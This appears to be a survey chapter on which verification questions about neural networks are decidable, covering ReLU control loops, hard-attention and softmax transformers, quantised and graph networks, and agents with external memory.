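If the starting value is 0.85, the first digit is 3, which is valid, and removing it leaves 0.4. The next digit is 1, also valid, and removing it leaves 0.6. The third digit is 2, so *e*(0.6) = 0.4 and the flag rises to 0.4, which makes the target permanently unreachable.

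If the machine halts after reading only the first two digits, the flag stays at 0. The reduction still works, because replacing the unread digits with valid ones gives a valid tape on which the machine does the same thing.

The flag makes the NP and NEXP results hold for boxes. The undecidability proof doesn't depend on the flag, because its single starting point is a valid code.

It is unclear how much of this applies to trained networks. The construction relies on each pop moving nearby points four times further apart. Some network designs prevent this by requiring that the update never increase the distance between two points. Bournez and colleagues expect the NEXP-complete and undecidable cases to disappear under this restriction, but have not proved it.

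### A network in a control loop

A feedforward network can also become part of an endless loop when it controls a physical system, which engineers call the plant. A cruise-control network, for example, reads the car's speed and its distance from the car ahead, and then sets the throttle. This changes the speed and the distance that the network reads next. The network itself has no memory, but the state of the car carries information from one step to the next. If *N* is the network and *P* describes how the plant reacts, the state after step *k* is

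$$x_k = P\big(x_{k-1}, N(x_{k-1})\big).$$

The safety question is whether any allowed starting state ever leads to a bad state, such as a collision. Researchers already knew that this question is undecidable for sufficiently complicated plants, even with no controller. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann prove that it remains undecidable even for a plant so simple that it only adopts the network's output as its next state.

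Their proof uses two-counter machines, which have a numbered list of instructions and two counters that hold whole numbers. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. Marvin Minsky proved that the halting problem for these machines is undecidable.

The state of the control loop consists of the current line number *p* and the two counters. For each line ℓ, the network computes

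$$a_\ell = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(p - \ell + 1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p - \ell)\big),$$

which is 1 if *p* = ℓ and 0 for every other whole number *p*. An instruction to increase a counter *c* then becomes *c* + $a_\ell$, and an instruction to decrease it becomes ReLU(*c* − $a_\ell$). Both add $a_\ell$ to the line number. For a jump to line *m*, the network computes $b = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_\ell - c)$, which is 1 only if line ℓ is current and the counter is zero. The new line number is

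$$p + a_\ell + (m - \ell - 1)\,b.$$

The network computes all the instructions in parallel, but only the one on the current line has any effect. The loop reaches the last line if and only if the machine halts. The network needs just three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights.

Schilling and Zimmermann also prove undecidability for networks with one hidden layer. They place the hidden layers side by side in one wide layer, so a calculation takes seven passes through the loop instead of one. A single 1 moves through seven extra positions to mark when the calculation finishes. In this construction, the number of inputs and outputs grows with the length of the simulated program.

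The counters in this proof can grow without limit, unlike any physical speed or distance. The problem would remain undecidable even if the state were restricted to a bounded range, because Siegelmann and Sontag's base-4 codes always stay between 0 and 1.

### Searching for unsafe runs

If the loop has only one starting state and is unsafe, a program can confirm this by simulating the loop until it reaches a bad state. A region of starting states usually contains infinitely many points, so trying them one by one is not enough.

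Schilling and Zimmermann handle such regions with the Büchi automata that Sälzer and colleagues built for ReLU networks. If another Büchi automaton describes the plant, the two can be combined into an automaton for one step of the loop, and chaining *k* copies gives an automaton for *k* steps. An emptiness test then shows whether any allowed starting state leads to a bad state after exactly *k* steps. Repeating the test for *k* = 0, 1, 2 and so on eventually finds a reachable bad state if there is one, so reachability is semidecidable for these plants.

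The method covers plants that switch between finitely many modes, with a linear rule for each mode and linear conditions for switching. Schilling and Zimmermann mention adaptive cruise control as an example.

This search never ends for a safe loop, so proving safety requires a different argument. One option is to find a region that contains every starting state and no bad state, and that the loop cannot leave in a single step from inside it. If linear inequalities describe the region and the plant is piecewise linear, an algorithm can check these conditions, because they involve only one pass through the network. But no algorithm can find such a region, or any other checkable proof, for every safe loop. Combined with the search for violations, such an algorithm would decide whether each loop is safe, and that problem is undecidable.

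### Limiting the number of steps

Safety becomes decidable if the requirement covers only the first *k* steps and the plant is piecewise linear. The verifier can chain together *k* copies of the network and the plant and check the result like any other piecewise linear function. When *k* is written in unary, verifying that no bad state occurs is coNP-complete, as it is for a single pass.

The same approach works when the environment is partly unpredictable. Suppose a network steers a robot across ice, and at each step the robot may go in the intended direction or slip to either side. Over ten steps, this gives $3^{10}$ = 59,049 possible paths. One bad path is enough for a violation, so a starting state and that path still make a short certificate, and the problem remains coNP-complete. In practice, a verifier can write a separate mixed-integer linear program for each path, solve many of them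 in parallel, and stop at the first violation.

Some requirements mix "for every outcome" with "for some outcome". For example, whatever happens on the first step, some outcome of the second must take the robot to its goal. Such requirements can encode logical formulas in which "for all" and "for some" alternate, with each step choosing the value of one variable, so checking them is PSPACE-hard. The problem is still decidable, because a verifier can write out every path, but the resulting program may be exponentially large.

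A bounded proof guarantees nothing after the last step it checks. If a controller acts ten times a second, a 50-step check covers five seconds and would miss a collision on step 51. The problem stays decidable for any finite number of steps, but each extra step adds another copy of every ReLU unit, and each added unit can double the number of cases to check.

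## Which questions about transformers can be decided

A transformer that acts as a recogniser always halts, so Rice's theorem doesn't tell us which questions about it are decidable. That depends mainly on how its attention works and how many bits it has for each number. The easiest case is a transformer in which each position copies from one other position instead of averaging over many. An algorithm can translate any such transformer into a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), to which the automata method applies.

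### Unique hard attention

Under unique hard attention, each position scores the other positions and copies the vector from the one with the highest score. A mask can limit the choice to earlier positions (strict future masking) or later ones (strict past masking). If several positions share the highest score, the layer always picks the leftmost, or always the rightmost. Each position then uses fixed weights to combine its own vector with the copy, and ReLU units can process the result. The transformer accepts the string if a weighted sum of the numbers at the last position is positive.

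Two such layers can check the earlier log rule, that no deletion d comes before the first confirmation c. In the first layer, each position looks only at earlier positions, where a c scores 1 and any other token scores 0. It therefore copies from a c if there is one. Let *d* be 1 if the position's own token is a deletion, and let *c′* be 1 if the copied token is a confirmation. The flag

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(d - c')$$

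is then 1 only at a deletion with no earlier confirmation. In the second layer, each position copies the flag *f′* from an earlier flagged position, if there is one. The last position computes 1 − *f* − *f′*, which is positive if and only if no deletion came too early. On the log "od", the flag at d is 1, so the result is 0 and the transformer rejects.

*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) proves the result in its title for transformers with strict masking and no positional encoding (extra numbers that tell each position where it is in the string). A language is star-free if it can be built from single symbols using union, concatenation and complement, without the star operator, which means "repeat any number of times". For example, the strings ab, abab, ababab and so on form a star-free language because they are the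 strings that start with a, end with b and never contain aa or bb, whereas the strings with an even number of a's do not form one. The star-free languages are also exactly those that LTL can define.

Real transformers average over positions, so this model is an idealisation. Yang and colleagues offer some evidence that it is a reasonable one. Researchers have often observed trained transformers putting nearly all their attention on very few positions. Also, although a transformer with ordinary attention can compute parity (whether the number of a's is even), in practice training fails to produce one that does.

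### From a transformer to a formula

The translation works because copying produces only finitely many different vectors, however long the string is. With three kinds of token, the first layer starts from three vectors. Each position combines one of these with one of three possible copies, or with nothing, so the layer produces at most 12 different vectors. The next layer produces at most 12 × 13 = 156 different vectors. Averaging has no such limit, since the average of a single 1 and any number of 0s can be 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

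For each layer and each vector *v*, the algorithm writes a formula that is true at exactly those positions where the layer outputs *v*. Suppose a layer uses strict future masking and picks the rightmost position in a tie. A position holding *u* copies the vector *a* if some earlier position holds *a*, every position in between has a lower score, and no position before it has a higher one. In LTL, "A since B" means that B was true at some earlier position and A has been true at every position in between, so the condition becomes

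$$\varphi_u \wedge \big(\textit{lower}\ \text{since}\ (\varphi_a \wedge \textit{nothing higher before})\big).$$

Here $\varphi_u$ and $\varphi_a$ are the previous layer's formulas for *u* and *a*. The new formula for *v* joins these conditions with "or", for every pair that combines to give *v*.

The number of vectors roughly squares at each attention layer, which suggests a formula of doubly exponential size, and Yang and colleagues' original translation did produce one that large. Bergsträßer and colleagues reduce the size to a single exponential by showing that every number the transformer passes on needs only polynomially many bits. Attention scores can need more bits, but the layer uses them only to choose a position and then discards them.

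Emptiness and equivalence are therefore decidable. The automata method then also decides whether a transformer meets an LTL specification.

### The cost of deciding emptiness

Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that emptiness and equivalence are both EXPSPACE-complete for these transformers. Testing whether an LTL formula is satisfiable takes memory polynomial in its length, and the formula here may be exponentially long, so exponential memory is enough. The harder part of the proof shows that no algorithm can use much less memory.

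It starts from a transformer that accepts only strings containing a complete binary count. With four bits, these look like

$$0000\,a_1\,\#\,0001\,a_2\,\#\,0010\,a_3\,\#\cdots\#\,1111\,a_{16}\,\#$$

where each $a_i$ is one of the letters a, b and c, and only the neighbouring pairs ab, bc, ba and cb are allowed. One accepted string begins 0000a#0001b#0010c#0011b#.

To check the count, the transformer collects the four bits to the left of each #, using one layer per bit. At each #, it then copies the bits collected at the previous # and compares the two numbers. Adding 1 to a binary number turns the 1s at its right-hand end into 0s and the next 0 into a 1, as when 0111 becomes 1000, so ReLU units can test whether the second number is one more than the first. The transformer checks the letters in a similar way. With 20 bits instead of four, every accepted string has more than a million blocks,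 but the transformer needs only a few more layers for each added bit.

The proof then arranges such blocks into a grid and replaces the letters with square tiles. Each tile has a colour on every side, and touching sides must match. The grid has $2^N$ columns and any number of rows. Deciding whether a given set of tiles can fill such a grid, with a particular tile in the last place, is EXPSPACE-complete. This is because one row can represent the $2^N$ cells of a Turing machine's tape, and the next row the tape one step later.

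The string lists the rows one after another, with each tile's column number in front of it. Checking a tile against its left-hand neighbour only requires a look at the previous block. The tile in the same column of the previous row may be millions of symbols away, but attention can find it in a single step. The score for two blocks is the number of bits on which their column numbers agree:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} \big(x_k y_k + (1 - x_k)(1 - y_k)\big).$$

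For four-bit numbers, 0101 scores 4 against 0101 and 3 against 0100. Blocks in the same column therefore score highest, and the rightmost of them is from the previous row. If the copied number is different, the tile is in the first row and the transformer applies the rule for the edge of the grid.

This transformer has polynomial size and accepts at least one string if and only if the tiles can fill the grid. An algorithm for emptiness would therefore solve the tiling problem. EXPSPACE is known to be strictly larger than P, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists even if P = NP.

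### Small transformers with very long shortest strings

The same construction can make even the shortest accepted string extremely long. A Turing machine with $2^n$ tape cells can write a 0 in every cell, treat the tape as a single binary number, and count up until every cell holds a 1. This takes at least $2^{2^n}$ steps. Each step adds a row of tiles, so the corresponding transformer accepts no string shorter than $2^{2^n}$ symbols, although its size is only polynomial in *n*. When *n* is 8, that is about $10^{77}$ symbols. No test on strings of practical length could distinguish this transformer from one that accepts nothing.

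Other formalisms need much larger descriptions of the same languages. A finite automaton that accepts at least one string accepts one with fewer symbols than the automaton has states, so an automaton for these languages needs more than $2^{2^n}$ states. A satisfiable LTL formula is true of some string at most exponentially longer than the formula, so the formula must be exponentially large in *n*. A recurrent network with *D* values of *k* bits each has at most $2^{kD}$ hidden states, so *kD* must also be exponential in *n*. Bergsträßer and colleagues conclude that transformers can be exponentially more succinct than LTL and fixed-precision recurrent networks, and doubly exponentially more succinct than finite automata.

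For LTL and automata, these gaps are the largest possible, because the translation above never produces a larger one. In the other direction, any LTL formula can be translated into a transformer of polynomial size. To compute "A since B" at a position, for example, the transformer finds the nearest earlier position where A is false or B is true, and checks whether B is true there.

The gaps concern specially built languages. It is not known whether training ever produces such compact transformers, and Bergsträßer and colleagues describe the experimental evidence as mixed.

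A small change in how ties are broken makes the problem easier. If every layer uses strict future masking and picks the leftmost position in a tie, emptiness is in NEXP. The formula then needs only the operator "at some earlier position", and satisfiability for that fragment of LTL is NP-complete. The log rule still works because a position can attend to any earlier c. The tiling check fails because it needs the most recent matching block, and the leftmost rule selects the first one. With strict future masking and the rightmost rule, emptiness remains EXPSPACE-hard.

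### Averaging and counting

A transformer can count if its attention can average. No finite automaton can handle the stack example from context-free grammars, in which each deletion uses up one earlier confirmation, but such a transformer can. It gives each c the value 1, each d the value −1 and each o the value 0. Each position then averages the values from the start of the log up to itself, and a negative average means that some deletion had no earlier confirmation to use up. Bollig uses two layers in a similar way to recognise well-formed strings of brackets.

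*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) shows that counting positions is enough to make emptiness undecidable for a transformer encoder, in which every position can attend to every other. The encoder uses average-hard attention, which takes the plain average over all positions that share the highest score. Its positional encoding gives position *i* both the number *i* and the sum 1 + 2 + … + *i*.

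The proof uses tiles again, but each row is now one tile longer than the row before. This triangle is large enough to hold any Turing machine's run, because a machine can visit at most one new cell per step. The sums in the positional encoding mark where the rows begin, so two layers can compute each tile's row and column. If we number the rows from 0 and position *k* is in row *i*, the next tile in the same column is at position *k* + *i* + 1. The transformer can attend directly to that position, so it can check every pair of touching tiles.

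In the EXPSPACE proof, the column number had a fixed number of bits, which limited each row to $2^N$ tiles. Here position numbers grow with the string, so rows can be arbitrarily long. The number of bits need not grow quickly. At position one million, the sum is about 5 × 10¹¹, which fits in 39 bits. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange prove that emptiness remains undecidable at logarithmic precision, where the number of bits per value grows only with the logarithm of the string's length.

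If the number of bits is fixed, the problem becomes decidable again. If the positional encoding also repeats with some period *p*, then any sufficiently long accepted string contains a piece whose length is a multiple of *p* and which can be cut out without changing the output. A transformer that accepts anything therefore accepts a string of at most exponential length, so emptiness is in NEXP. This holds for average-hard attention and for softmax attention, which language models use.

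With arbitrary positional encodings, emptiness at fixed precision is still decidable but NEXP-hard. The hardness proof covers only average-hard attention. The NEXP bound for periodic encodings doesn't conflict with the EXPSPACE-hardness result, because these encoders have no masks or tie-breaking rules and so can't look up the most recent matching block.

A limit on input length also makes the problem decidable, whatever the attention or precision, provided that a computer can evaluate the transformer. For a class of transformers that includes the encoders in the undecidability proof, the problem is NP-complete if the limit is written in unary and NEXP-complete if it is written in binary. This is the same pattern as for a ReLU network that runs on its own output.

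### Polynomial equations in two layers

The triangular tiling depends on an unusual positional encoding and on average-hard attention, so it leaves open whether softmax alone could cause undecidability. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) shows that emptiness is undecidable even for softmax transformers with only two attention layers, no masks and no positional encoding.

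Their proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for an algorithm that decides whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such algorithm exists. In the transformer proof, the number of times each letter occurs in a string represents the value of an unknown.

The equation *x*² − 2*y*² = 1 has the solution *x* = 3, *y* = 2. The matching string is "aaabb" followed by an end marker, six positions in all. The first layer gives every position the same attention score, so softmax attention averages over them equally, producing the frequencies 3/6 for a, 2/6 for b and 1/6 for the end marker.

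The second layer has to multiply these frequencies, which ReLU units can't do for two arbitrary numbers. But the switch from the Turing machine simulation can multiply a number between 0 and 1 by either 0 or 1. Each a keeps the value 3/6 and every other position gets 0. Averaging again gives

$$\frac{3 \times \tfrac36}{6} = \frac{9}{36},$$

which is *x*² divided by the square of the number of positions. The same method gives 4/36 for *y*² and 1/36 for the constant 1. The left side minus the right side is then 9/36 − 8/36 − 1/36 = 0, so the transformer accepts.

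For the string "aab", the result is 4/16 − 2/16 − 1/16 = 1/16, so the transformer rejects. The result is always an integer multiple of the end marker's squared frequency, so it is zero exactly when it lies strictly between minus and plus that squared frequency. Equations of higher degree can be split into quadratic ones by adding unknowns, as when *x*³ = *y* becomes *z* = *x*² and *xz* = *y*. Two layers are therefore enough for equations of any degree. The undecidability result does not hold for one layer.

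Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues note that logarithmic precision is enough for this proof too. The proof fails at fixed precision because of rounding. In the standard 16-bit floating-point format, the end marker's squared frequency rounds to zero once a string has about 5,800 tokens, and rounding errors in the sum cause mistakes in much shorter strings.

They also trained softmax encoders to tell whether the number of b's in a string was at most the *k*th power of the number of a's, for *k* from 1 to 5. Trained on strings of up to 500 letters, the networks were about 99 per cent accurate at those lengths and at least 94 per cent accurate on strings of 501 to 1,000 letters. So transformers can learn to approximate non-linear counting, but the undecidability proof requires exact answers on strings of every length.

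### When a transformer can write intermediate steps

A language model usually writes many tokens before its final answer, and each new token becomes part of its input. This practice, known as chain of thought, gives the transformer a memory that grows as it writes. With no limit on the number of tokens, it can simulate any Turing machine. Earlier proofs used forms of hard attention, but *Softmax Transformers Are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves the result for softmax attention.

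The transformer simulates a counter machine, the kind of machine that Schilling and Zimmermann used for control loops. Each token it writes names one of the machine's instructions. To find a counter's current value, the transformer multiplies each instruction's effect on that counter by the number of times the instruction appears in the text so far, then adds the results to the counter's starting value.

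For example, to decide parity (whether the number of a's is even), the machine starts with the number of a's in a counter and repeatedly subtracts 2. On the input "aaaa", the counter starts at 4, so the transformer writes the token for "subtract 2". It then counts four a's and one subtraction, which leaves 2, and writes the same token again. The remaining value is now 4 − 2 × 2 = 0, so it writes the accepting token. On "aaa", the value goes from 3 to 1 to −1, where no instruction applies, so the transformer rejects.

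The proof relies on several idealisations:

- the attention scores are multiplied by the logarithm of the text's length, because otherwise softmax spreads attention too thinly over long texts;
- some units may jump straight from 0 to 1, which ReLU units can only approximate;
- the precision of the internal values may grow with the text.

If the order of the letters doesn't matter, as in parity, the transformer needs no positional encoding. For arbitrary languages, the construction adds a relative positional encoding, which changes the attention score between two positions according to a fixed rule. The transformer writes dummy tokens until the text's length, written in binary, encodes where each letter occurs in the input. For an input of *m* letters, that length is at least $2^{m+1}$, so an input of 40 letters needs more than two trillion tokens before the simulation begins.

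Jiang and colleagues also trained small decoders on tasks such as recognising prime numbers. After training on inputs of up to 100 symbols, decoders with this positional encoding were 100 per cent accurate on binary inputs of up to 300 symbols, while those without it failed almost completely on inputs longer than 100 symbols. These experiments show that training can find the construction for particular tasks, but those tasks are all decidable.

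If such a decoder can take unlimited steps, no algorithm can decide in general whether it accepts a given input, because that is the halting problem. Rice's theorem also applies, since the construction translates any Turing machine into a decoder. Limiting the number of steps makes every question about a single input decidable. Yang and colleagues cite earlier proofs that transformers with average-hard attention and polynomially many steps recognise exactly the languages in P. But even with a step limit, whether a transformer accepts any input at all can be undecidable at growing precision, because Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues showed this for transformers that write no intermediate steps.

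### Which case is closest to a deployed language model

The table shows whether an algorithm can decide if a transformer accepts at least one string.

| Attention | Precision | Positional information | Generated steps | Emptiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique hard | Fixed, or exact fractions | Strict masks | None | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Unique hard, leftmost in ties | Fixed, or exact fractions | Strict future mask | None | In NEXP |
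| Softmax or average-hard | Fixed | Periodic encoding | None | In NEXP |
| Average-hard | Fixed | Any encoding | None | Decidable, NEXP-hard |
| Average-hard | Logarithmic | Encoding with *i* and 1 + … + *i* | None | Undecidable |
| Softmax or average-hard, two layers | Logarithmic | None | None | Undecidable |
| Softmax with scaled scores | Growing | Causal mask and relative encoding | Unlimited | Undecidable |

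The row for softmax at fixed precision with a periodic encoding is the closest to a deployed language model, which uses softmax and a fixed number of bits per value. The undecidability results don't apply to such a model, because they all need precision that grows with the text. The EXPSPACE-hardness result doesn't automatically apply either, because it is for unique hard attention, which can do more than fixed-precision softmax. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave the succinctness of fixed-precision softmax transformers to future work.

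Even this row leaves out several features of real models. Its encoders have no masks, whereas a language model uses a causal mask that lets each position attend to itself and everything before it. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) proves that fixed-precision softmax transformers with strict future masking, where each position attends only to earlier ones, and no positional encoding recognise exactly the languages definable in a fragment of first-order logic, all of which are star-free. Letting each position also attend to itself makes these transformers weaker. The first two positions of a string that begins "bb" then always hold identical vectors, because each sees only b's, and no such transformer can recognise exactly the strings that begin this way.

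The row also covers only a single pass, while a language model generates text over many passes. If a context window limits the combined length of prompt and answer, only finitely many texts are possible, so questions about them are decidable in principle. Existing robustness tools for transformers are incomplete, so neither the undecidability theorems nor the hardness results rule them out.

Rounding can make a sum inside an attention layer depend on the order in which the hardware adds the terms. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 equals 1, but 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) equals 0. Bergsträßer and colleagues extend their results to fixed precision only by assuming that this order never changes.

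*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) is a more recent attempt to translate language models themselves. It reduces decoder-only transformers to automata whose transitions carry numerical weights. The method needs matrices whose size grows as $|\Sigma|^{2\theta}$, where $|\Sigma|$ is the number of different tokens and $\theta$ is a cut-off that controls how much of the transformer's behaviour the automaton captures. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a cut-off of only 2, that is about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. Nobody has yet tried the method on a real transformer.

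## Does finite memory make every network decidable?

The undecidability proofs for neural networks all need something unlimited, such as the number of digits in a hidden value or the size of a counter. Real computers have a fixed amount of memory, which suggests a short argument that the theorems don't matter in practice:

1. A deployed network runs on hardware with finitely many bits.
2. A system with finitely many bits has finitely many states, so it is a finite automaton.
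3. An algorithm can answer any question about the behaviour of a finite automaton.
4. Every behavioural question about a deployed network is therefore decidable.

### What the argument gets right

A deterministic machine with *B* bits of memory and no further input either stops or returns to an earlier state within $2^B$ steps. If it returns to an earlier state, it will run forever, so a program can decide whether the machine halts by running it for up to $2^B$ steps. Schuurmans (2023) accordingly treats any deterministic language model that reads a bounded amount of text as a finite automaton in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*.

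The same reasoning covers state space models, which process a sequence by updating a running state. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) shows that the question of whether such a model accepts at least one string becomes decidable if either the input length or the number of bits per value has a fixed limit.

Finite memory does not make every question about a network decidable, because checking a finite automaton against a context-free specification is undecidable unless the inputs also have a maximum length.

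### Counting states and inputs

A recurrent network with 1,000 hidden values of 16 bits each has up to $2^{16{,}000}$ hidden states, or about 3 × 10⁴⁸¹⁶, although the hidden state takes only two kilobytes. A computer checking a billion billion states every second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10³⁵ of them.

For a language model with a vocabulary of *V* tokens and a window of *L* tokens, the number of possible inputs is

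$$V + V^2 + \cdots + V^L \approx V^L.$$

Schuurmans gives 4,096 tokens as an example window size. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a window of that size allows about $10^{19{,}247}$ possible inputs. A window of a million tokens would allow about $10^{4{,}698{,}970}$.

There are too many cases to check separately, but that doesn't prove that verification is hard. A verifier can handle a ReLU network over the real numbers, which has infinitely many inputs, by reasoning about whole regions of inputs at once.

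In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) did something similar for a network that classifies images of handwritten digits using 6-bit arithmetic. They tested whether small changes to an image's 784 pixels could change its label. If each pixel can go up or down by one step, there are up to $3^{784}$, or about $10^{374}$, possible images. Their tool settled all 99 cases it tried at this distance. When each pixel could move by four steps, it settled 54 of 97.

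The tool checks the network without listing the images. It translates the network and the specification into a logical formula and passes it to a solver, which searches for a counterexample. Before running the solver, the tool calculates a range for the input to each unit. If the whole range is below zero, the unit always outputs zero, and the solver can ignore its other cases. Without this simplification, the tool settled 88 cases across all distances instead of 318.

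### The worst case for finite networks

A network's weights compactly describe its automaton, since a program can use them to compute the next state from the current one without storing the whole graph. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) recall Galperin and Wigderson's result that emptiness for compactly described automata is in PSPACE.

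The reason is that an algorithm can search for a path without remembering all the states it has visited. To check whether state *s* can lead to state *t* within $2^i$ steps, it tries every possible midpoint *m* and checks whether *s* can lead to *m*, and *m* to *t*, within $2^{i-1}$ steps each, using the same memory for both checks. With 16,000 bits of hidden state, this recursion is 16,000 levels deep and stores a few states at each level, so about 100 megabytes is enough. However, the search takes even longer than listing the states.

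A faster method for every case is unlikely, because the problem is also PSPACE-hard. A recurrent network with a few bits per value can simulate a Turing machine limited to *n* tape cells by storing the whole tape in its hidden state and computing each step with ReLU units. If each input symbol triggers the next step, the network accepts some string if and only if the machine eventually accepts. A polynomial-time algorithm would therefore mean that P = NP. For transformers with unique hard attention, emptiness is EXPSPACE-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

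### Quantised feedforward networks

Engineers often quantise a trained network so that it runs faster. The network then has finitely many possible inputs, but reachability for quantised feedforward networks is still NP-hard. Alsmann and colleagues point out that the reduction from 3SAT uses only the numbers 0, 1/2 and 1, which almost any arithmetic can represent exactly, so the reduction also works for quantised networks.

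Henzinger and colleagues prove a stronger result, PSPACE-hardness, for bit-vector specifications, which can apply "and", "or" and "not" to whole strings of bits. Their proof starts from logical formulas that mix "for all" and "for some", such as "for every *x* there is a *y* that differs from *x*". Writing the two possible values of *x* side by side gives the string 01. Writing the *y* chosen for each value gives another two-bit string, and 10 works because it differs from 01 in both positions.

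A formula with *k* "for all" variables has $2^k$ cases, so each string needs $2^k$ bits. The network outputs a fixed string for each "for all" variable, and its input determines the strings for the "for some" variables. The specification then checks the formula at every bit position at once. With 20 "for all" variables, each string has 1,048,576 bits, but the instance stays short because it only needs to include this length as a number. As with time limits on recurrent networks, the way the number is written affects the problem's computational complexity.

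Henzinger and colleagues attribute the extra hardness to quantisation, while Alsmann and colleagues attribute it to the richer specifications. According to the latter's own results, it takes both a bit-vector specification and a bit-width that the instance gives as a separate binary number:

| Network and arithmetic | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
|---|---|---|
| Already quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
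| Exact weights, with a separate bit-width for fixed-point arithmetic | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact weights, with a separate bit-width for floating-point arithmetic | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXP |

To prove the PSPACE upper bound, Alsmann and colleagues build an automaton that reads the input and output numbers starting from their last bits and stores little more than carries and a guess about which units are active. Floating-point numbers are harder to handle because two numbers with different exponents must be aligned before they can be added, and the automaton may have to store many bits to do this. If the exponent has a fixed number of bits, the problem is PSPACE-complete for floating-point numbers too.

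The proof for linear specifications with a separate bit-width is less convincing. It uses a bound on the length of solutions from exact linear programming without showing that the bound still holds after rounding. This doubt does not apply to networks that are already quantised, because there the input is a short certificate.

### Quantised graph networks

A network with finite precision can still have infinitely many possible inputs. A graph neural network, for example, takes a graph as input, such as a social network, and repeatedly updates the values at each node using the sum of its neighbours' values. The graph can be any size, however few bits each value has.

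Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard (2025) use the example of a network that detects bots in *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*. The network gives an account that sends *x* messages a minute a score of *x*/125. An account that sends exactly 100 messages a minute scores 0.8, so the network meets the specification that every account sending at least 100 scores at least 0.6, but not the stricter one that requires at least 0.9.

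In general, an output can depend only on nodes that are no more links away than the network has layers. The algorithm guesses the values at neighbouring nodes and follows one branch at a time, discarding each before starting the next, so it needs only polynomial memory. The problem is already hard with 3-bit numbers. Verification is in coNP if the number of layers has a fixed limit and the instance gives the maximum number of neighbours in unary.

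Many graph networks also have a global readout, which lets every node use a sum over the whole graph. Every node contributes to that sum, so the algorithm can't discard a branch as easily. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues, 2025) proves that deciding whether such a network accepts any graph is NEXP-complete. If the graph's size is limited, searching for a counterexample is NP-complete.

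### Agents with external memory

A transformer's memory depends on its window as well as its precision, so the memory can grow without limit if the window can. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that transformers with a constant number of bits and a window of length *s*(*n*) can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to *s*(*n*), if *s*(*n*) is at least the input length *n*.

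*Position* (2026) objects that lengthening the window for longer inputs produces a family of systems rather than one system that handles every input. Deployed models have a fixed window, and other software selects what goes into it. That software may also store text elsewhere and retrieve it later, so a finite model can be part of a system with no fixed memory limit.

Schuurmans demonstrated this by connecting the language model Flan-U-PaLM 540B to an external memory and using it to run a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two tape symbols. He did not change the model's weights. Each state has its own prompt. At every step, a simple program inserts the current tape symbol into the prompt, the model replies with what to write, which way to move and which prompt to load next, and the program carries out the reply. For example, if the machine reads 0 in the first state, the model's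 reply is to write 0, move right and go to the second state.

There are at most 30 combinations of state and symbol, so Schuurmans could check the model's reply to every prompt it can receive in this system. But no algorithm can decide, for every initial content of the memory, whether the system eventually halts. Verifying the network completely is therefore not enough to verify the system that contains it.

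Later work varies the form of the memory. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) removes the separate memory and relies on the model's own generated text. *Neural Paging* (2026) restates the result for external memory that grows with the length of the input. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that a single fixed-precision transformer with a common positional encoding can't do arithmetic on inputs of every length, even if it writes intermediate steps. Rounding makes its position codes repeat and reduces some attention weights to zero. However, for any Turing machine, there is an agent that imitates it using fixed-precision transformers, a memory and simple tools.

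Tools can cause the same problem even when the agent is simple. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, describe an agent that uses a computer to run a harmless program *p* on the user's input and then, if *p* halts, to run a dangerous program. The agent is unsafe on an input exactly when *p* halts on it. If *p* can simulate every Turing machine, no algorithm can decide which inputs are unsafe.

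Limiting the length of the user's input does not help, because *p* may use any amount of memory even on a short input. Franco and Gershenson prove that no algorithm can list, for every limit *N*, the unsafe inputs shorter than *N*. They find that the problem is decidable and PSPACE-complete when the context, the values and the running time all have limits.

External memory is finite too. A one-terabyte disk holds 8 × 10¹² bits, so an agent that can write only to that disk is part of a finite system. The same is true of every program on a laptop, and finite memory hasn't made ordinary software easy to verify. The limit also changes when someone adds a disk. For an agent that can rent storage or post text on websites, a verifier may have no useful limit to work with.

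A verifier can sometimes avoid the problem by treating everything the agent reads from outside as an arbitrary input. If the rest of the agent is finite, the model used for verification is then finite too, and a proof holds whatever the files contain. This approach produces more false alarms, because the verifier also considers file contents that could never occur.

### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

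The finite-state argument is about the program that actually runs, whereas many verifiers analyse an ideal network with exact real numbers. A proof about the ideal network can be false for the program. Consider a network with one ReLU unit:

$$N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 16{,}777{,}216) - 16{,}777{,}216.$$

With exact arithmetic, *N*(*x*) = *x* for every *x* between 0 and 1, so the output is at least 1/2 whenever *x* is at least 1/2. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers have only 24 significant bits, so the sum inside the brackets rounds to 16,777,216 for every *x* in this range, and the program always outputs 0. The proof is correct for exact arithmetic, but the program violates the specification on every input from 1/2 to 1.

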